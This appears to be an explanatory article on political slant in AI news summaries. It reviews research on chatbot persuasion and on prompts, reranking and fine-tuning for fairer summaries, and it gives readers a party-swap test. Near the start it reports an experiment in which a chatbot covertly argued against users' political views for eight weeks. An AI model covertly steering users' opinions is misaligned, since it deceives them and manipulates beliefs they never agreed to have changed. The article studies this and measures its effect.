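Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, calls its effects modest but says they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts (AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*). A much longer experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave 3,160 people one of three things:

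- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

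The default history text's effect, 0.14 standard deviations, falls between the two. If this effect added up with each reading, one reading a week would move people by more than one standard deviation in eight weeks. The covert chatbot, which was meant to change people's minds, moved them about a thirtieth as far.

The two experiments measured different things, though. Shu and colleagues asked people for their opinions right after they read a text about the subject. The covert chatbot could influence people only when its subject came up, which may have happened only rarely, and it was arguing against a view they already held. Someone who reads political summaries every morning would see the relevant subjects far more often.

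The estimate for covert argument is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, its margin of error was probably between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how well people's earlier opinions predicted their later ones. The true effect could therefore be zero, or more than twice the estimate.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) argues similarly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* In a study of nearly 20,000 conversations, the best models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass persuasion, but a small, steady effect of slanted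 summaries would be very hard to detect in election results or opinion polls.

### Small shifts across many readers

Nobody seems to have followed readers of ordinary AI news summaries for months and compared them with people who read something else. Such an experiment would need about 13,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as 0.034 standard deviations. Measuring everyone's opinions beforehand could cut that to about 5,000 per group, if the earlier opinions predicted the later ones well (a correlation of 0.8).

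Even a shift that small could matter in a close vote. Suppose that 10 million people vote in a referendum on rent caps, and that 15% of them get news from chatbots at least sometimes, the share that Pew found among American adults. If slanted summaries move 1 in 100 of these people from "no" to "yes", 15,000 people change sides and the margin changes by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. If the summaries in search results had the same effect on the 77% who see them at least sometimes, the margin would change by about 1.5 points. A few referendums are decided by margins that small.

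These figures are probably too high, because many search summaries have nothing to do with politics and people may forget what they read by the time they vote. The calculation also assumes that people would otherwise have read something neutral. Someone who used to read a partisan article and now reads a browser's milder summary of it may be less influenced than before.

The direction of the slant matters as much as its size. When newspapers lean different ways, their effects on the public partly cancel out. If the most popular summarisers all leaned the same way, their effects would add up, even if each reader's opinion changed only slightly.

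## What users can do

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that telling a model to be neutral makes its answers to political questions seem less slanted, but neutral prompts have had mixed results with news summaries. The evidence is better for having a model write several summaries and keeping the best one. Retraining a model on its own best summaries has worked better still, though few readers can do that. Other sensible advice, such as reading sources from more than one side, is largely untested as a remedy for slanted summaries.

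### Asking for a fairer summary

*When Bigger Isn't Better* describes the FairNews trials, in which researchers gave four prompts to mid-sized models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

| Prompt | What it asked for | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Separate facts from opinions and balance the perspectives | Usually more neutral wording and a closer match to the mix of sources |
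| Persona | Act as an unbiased assistant | Similar to the instruction |
| Step-by-step guidance | Include several sides, point out one-sided articles and add no opinions | Smallest gain in neutral wording, but the most consistent results |
| Publisher labels | Use each outlet's name and leaning, and keep its emphasis | Largest gain in neutral wording, but the worst summaries |

A prompt that improved one model family's summaries sometimes did little for another's. The step-by-step guidance is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know how a model will respond, because it never made the summaries much worse.

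In all three families, the prompts reduced the share of people, organisations and places that the summaries named, which was only 8% to 10% to begin with. A "balanced" summary of the rent story might therefore say that "officials" expect fewer new homes, without naming the budget office. Adding "name everyone whose claims you use" to the prompt might prevent this, but the researchers did not test it.

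The publisher labels lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score for word overlap between summary and sources from 0.375 to 0.337. But these scores look odd, because the labels lowered them by 0.037 or 0.038 for nearly every Llama and Qwen model, whatever its size, and the other prompts' effects were almost as uniform. The effects would normally vary more between models that write with some randomness switched on, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

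The researchers also had the largest model in each family compare the family's summaries in pairs and pick the fairest. With Gemma, the chosen summaries matched the mix of sources better but did worse on most other measures. With Llama, they divided the space more equally but changed little otherwise. With Qwen, hardly anything changed. The researchers suggest that Gemma's judge was too small to follow the instructions well, but that doesn't explain why Qwen's judge, the largest of the three, made so little difference. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they required both equal representation of all sides and the same proportions as the sources, which is impossible when the sources lean one way.

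None of these methods had much effect on sentiment towards named people. According to the paper, a model encodes this sentiment deep in its internal activity, while a prompt mainly changes surface wording. A model would also have to keep track of several people at once and preserve context that often disappears when a text is shortened. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

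Two simpler causes probably contribute. Most of the prompts asked for objectivity or balance, which can conflict with preserving a harsh or admiring portrayal. The publisher-label prompt asked for both a neutral tone and the original sentiment. The measure is also coarse, because it tracks only two names per event. Suppose half of a senator's mentions in the sources are neutral and half are negative. A summary that mentions the senator once will be 0.5 away from the sources, whether that mention is neutral or negative.

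### Picking the best of several summaries

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) asked models to summarise what one political side argued in a handful of opinion passages. Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine summaries of each set of passages, and software kept the one that a Qwen model scored highest. People then checked a sample of summaries for coverage, the share of the side's key points that the summary includes, and faithfulness, the share of the summary's points that the passages support.

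| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary summary | 0.347 | 0.642 |
| Best of nine | 0.410 | 0.673 |
| Model retrained on its own best summaries | 0.437 | 0.724 |

The retraining used preference tuning, which taught the model to prefer the high-scoring summary in each pair over the low-scoring one. Having a model criticise and revise its own work, or having several copies of it debate, improved coverage slightly but did little for faithfulness.

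Even the retrained model left out an average of 2.5 key points and kept 1.7, so the best summary available may still be incomplete. But picking the best summary worked better here than in the FairNews trials. One likely reason is that the scoring model rated each summary on two things it could check against the passages, while the FairNews judge scored five kinds of fairness.

Readers can ask for the same summary three or four times, each in a new conversation, and keep the one that covers the most of the article. Coverage is a better test than how reasonable a summary sounds, because a summary may sound reasonable to readers just because it shares their politics.

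### Keeping the article's framing

Someone who asks for a summary of an opinion column usually wants to know how strongly the columnist felt. Liu, Feng and colleagues made an early attempt to preserve this in *P^3SUM* (2023). They had six older systems summarise news articles and used a classifier to label each article and summary left, centre or right. More than half of the summaries got a different label from their article.

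The classifier may have caused much of these differences in labels. In two standard collections, summaries written by people also got a different label from the article 57% and 61% of the time. Some journalists may well have changed an article's stance when they shortened it, but a classifier can also misread a one-sentence summary.

Liu and colleagues also added an instruction to preserve the article's stance. It helped in only 8 of 18 comparisons across six models and three collections, though three of those models were not built to follow instructions. Their own system worked differently. It started from random noise and refined the whole summary over many steps. At each step, the classifier checked the draft, and the software adjusted it towards the article's stance:

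new draft = draft + λ × (the direction of change that makes the article's label more likely)

Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The summaries matched the article's label 54% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% to 54% for the other systems. But the same classifier steered and graded the summaries, so some of the gain may come from fitting the summaries to that classifier.

In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) used ordinary prompts to try to get summaries that preserve moral framing, meaning words that present an action as right or wrong, and had people check the results. Their example is a report in which campaign groups strongly condemn an American climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but leaves out how strongly they felt.

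Liscio and colleagues compared five prompts on 60 articles. The plain one only asked for a summary of up to 200 words. Another also asked the model to preserve the author's moral framing. The other three added a list of morally loaded words to keep, which came from the model, a classifier trained to find them, or people who had read the article. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B, with ratings from 1 to 5. The articles averaged about 19 loaded words and 4.3 quotations.

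| Prompt | Loaded words kept | Quotations | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.9 | 1.2 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Preserve the framing | 6.5 | 1.3 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Model lists the words first | 7.3 | 4.0 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Classifier lists the words | 8.8 | 3.4 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| People list the words | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

Eight media and communication researchers rated the plain summaries significantly lower than all the others. The 62 crowd workers saw a clear improvement only when the list came from the classifier or from people. Ordinary readers have access to neither, so the evidence for the prompts they can use comes from the eight researchers, who looked at only 24 articles.

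Those prompts can also lead the model to add moral framing that the article didn't contain. When the experts explained their ratings, 14% of the comments on the simple instruction and 23% of those on the model's own list were about such framing. One summary called some revelations "a blow for the Trump campaign", which the article had not done. Another quoted protesters as calling the American plan "regrettable" and "negative", when they had said it was regrettable that the United States had taken a negative stand.

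Liscio and colleagues suggest showing readers a summary that keeps the article's framing next to a neutral one. Users can request each summary separately and compare the two to see which words express the author's judgment.

### A routine for readers

These six steps combine the tested methods with some that are merely sensible:

1. Say which kind of neutrality you want. (Tested on news, with mixed results.)
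2. Ask who made each claim, and ask for exact quotations. (Partly tested on news.)
3. Have the model list the article's facts, then check which ones the summary left out. (Tested on medical notes.)
4. Check any loaded sentence against the article. (A tool for this was tested on medical records.)
5. Compare summaries by models from different developers. (Not tested as a remedy for slant.)
6. Read articles from more than one side. (Not tested as a remedy for slanted summaries.)

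A request to "be neutral" is ambiguous, because it could mean keeping the article's slant or removing it. For an opinion column, a user could instead ask the model to "keep the author's emphasis and strong language, and make clear that these are the author's views". For the rent story, a user could ask it to "include the main expected benefit and the main expected cost, and say who made each forecast". This would fix the biggest fault in both the tenants' and the builders' versions.

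Asking for quotations makes a summary easier to check, because a reader can search the article for the exact words. The protesters' example shows why it helps to read the whole sentence around each quotation.

For the third step, "is anything missing?" is a poor question to ask a model. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each test paired a complete note with a copy that had one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight kinds of checker gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports a similar weakness with poems,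 number sequences and computer code, even though its omissions were simple deletions.

It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. When a single prompt asked for both steps, the model flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. It still missed most omissions, so a summary that passes this check may still be incomplete.

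A good list would show that the tenants' version of the rent story leaves out five things: the 21 to 18 vote, the 8% drop in new homes, the exemption for newer buildings, the opposition leader's quotation and the governor's silence. The reader then has to decide which of them matter, and models are not much help with this. Without written criteria, two leading models barely agreed on which medical details were important (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 means chance-level agreement).

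Links from a summary to its source make the summary quicker to check. In *Traceable Text* (2024), people answered questions about medical records significantly faster when phrases in an AI summary linked to the matching passages. If a chatbot provides links, it is worth opening at least the one behind the most surprising claim.

Replacing a few loaded words may not make a slanted text more acceptable to the other side. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that small word changes to partisan news had no significant effect on conservative readers' trust in it. The researchers then tried changing how headlines presented the whole issue. They also repeated the experiments with models in place of readers, and found that models overestimate how well such changes work. So when a model labels its own rewrite neutral, that is weak evidence that it is.

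Comparing models helps most when they disagree. If one summary mentions the 8% drop and another doesn't, the reader knows what to look for in the article. Agreement is less informative because models may share a slant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The study used exam questions, so the results may not hold for summaries.

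Only the last step can reveal what the original reporter left out. A chatbot can help find the articles, but its choice of outlets may lean one way, so it is better to pick the outlets from a site such as AllSides.

### A swap test for party bias

A reader can test whether a chatbot treats two parties alike by swapping the parties in real articles and comparing the summaries. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) ran this kind of test on about 244,000 articles that mentioned either Donald Trump or Joe Biden, replacing the name with that of another president. The three systems that wrote their own sentences tended to mention Trump less often than other presidents whose names were put in the same article.

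Zhou and Tan don't call this an anti-Trump bias, and naming a politician less often in a critical article could even help that politician. Most of the systems also linked the title "Vice President" with Biden more than with the other politicians, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. Output about a famous person reflects whatever the model has learned about that person, so a test of party bias works better with invented names.

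A small version could go like this:

1. Collect 20 articles about events that could involve either party, such as a governor's veto or a senator's speech.
2. Give the politicians invented names. Then make a second copy of each article with the parties exchanged and nothing else changed.
3. Have the chatbot summarise all 40 texts with the same request, each in a new conversation with its memory turned off.
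4. Replace the main politician's party with "Party X" in every summary and hide any other clue to it. Ask someone else to pick the summary in each pair that treats that politician more kindly.
5. Look up which party the politician belonged to in each of the kinder summaries, and count.

Suppose the kinder summary goes to the same party in 15 of the 20 pairs. If the chatbot had no preference, each pair would be like a coin toss. A sign test calculates how often 20 tosses would give a result at least this lopsided in either direction:

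*p* = 2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 pairs out of 20. A result this lopsided would happen by chance about 4% of the time, just below the usual 5% threshold. With 14 pairs instead of 15, *p* would be 0.12, so a single doubtful judgment can change the conclusion. The tester should therefore decide in advance how to handle ties. The usual solution is to leave them out and run the sign test on the remaining pairs.

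A result of 15 out of 20 is some evidence of a preference but gives little indication of how strong it is. The true share of pairs in which the chatbot favours that party could be anywhere from 51% to 91%, and the difference within a pair might be only one softer adjective. A more even result wouldn't show that the chatbot is neutral. A chatbot that favoured one party in 65% of all such pairs would reach 15 in a 20-pair test only about a quarter of the time. Someone who tests five unbiased chatbots this way has a 19% chance of finding a statistically significant bias in at least one of them by luck.

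Like any audit, the test can't show where a preference comes from, and its result applies only to the version of the chatbot and the kind of article tested. It also doesn't detect slant on issues. A chatbot that always told the rent story from the tenants' side, whichever party sponsored the bill, would pass the test while favouring rent caps.

### What organisations can do

Many methods for reducing bias involve retraining a model or editing its internal numbers. *REFER* (2025) points out that these methods need direct access to the model, which users of closed models usually lack. A news organisation that runs an open model has that access and can fine-tune the model to write fairer summaries.

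*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* describes FairPO, a method for training models to cover different groups more fairly. For each set of documents, the model writes three summaries. The first uses the full set. For the second, software removes a tenth of the documents, taken from the group that got too much coverage. For the third, it removes a tenth from the group that got too little. Software then picks the fairest and least fair summaries using Equal Coverage, which compares how well a summary covers each group, and preference tuning trains the model to favour the fairest. The training gives more weight to summaries that correct an imbalance across the whole collection of document sets.

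The researchers tested this method with three small models on sets of 20 tweets labelled left, centre or right. The average imbalance in a summary fell by 6% to 11%. The imbalance across all the summaries combined, which shows a consistent lean, fell by 20% to 34%. Ordinary preference tuning on fair and unfair summaries did about as well on these tweets, so the simpler method may be enough.

A prompt asking for fair summaries also reduced the consistent lean, but it could badly damage quality. A separate model compared Gemma 2's summaries with and without the prompt, and rated those without it better far more often, by a margin of 43 percentage points on fluency and 51 on both relevance and factual accuracy. For Mistral, the margin was at most 6 points. FairPO did not reduce quality for any of the models.

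These were 50-word summaries of tweets, so a news organisation would have to repeat the test on articles. It should also avoid testing with the measure it trained on. FairPO trains on Equal Coverage, and half of its test results use the same measure, so some of the improvement may be specific to that measure. When people compared 30 pairs of summaries, they judged FairPO's fairer than those from ordinary preference tuning in 18 pairs and less fair in 9, but these were summaries of product reviews.

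A better test would count the facts that help each side, as the proposed experiment on fine-tuning data does. Editors with different politics could compare the old and new models' summaries of 200 new articles without knowing which model wrote which. Suppose the balance moved left in 40 articles, moved right in 18 and stayed the same in 142. A sign test on the 58 articles where it moved gives a *p* below 0.01, so the fine-tuning very probably pushed the summaries to the left.

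The organisation should also test the new model's opinions on subjects outside its training data, since training on even balanced answers about economics moved GPT-4.1 to the right. An organisation that uses another company's model can't control when the model changes, so it should repeat the summary test after every update.
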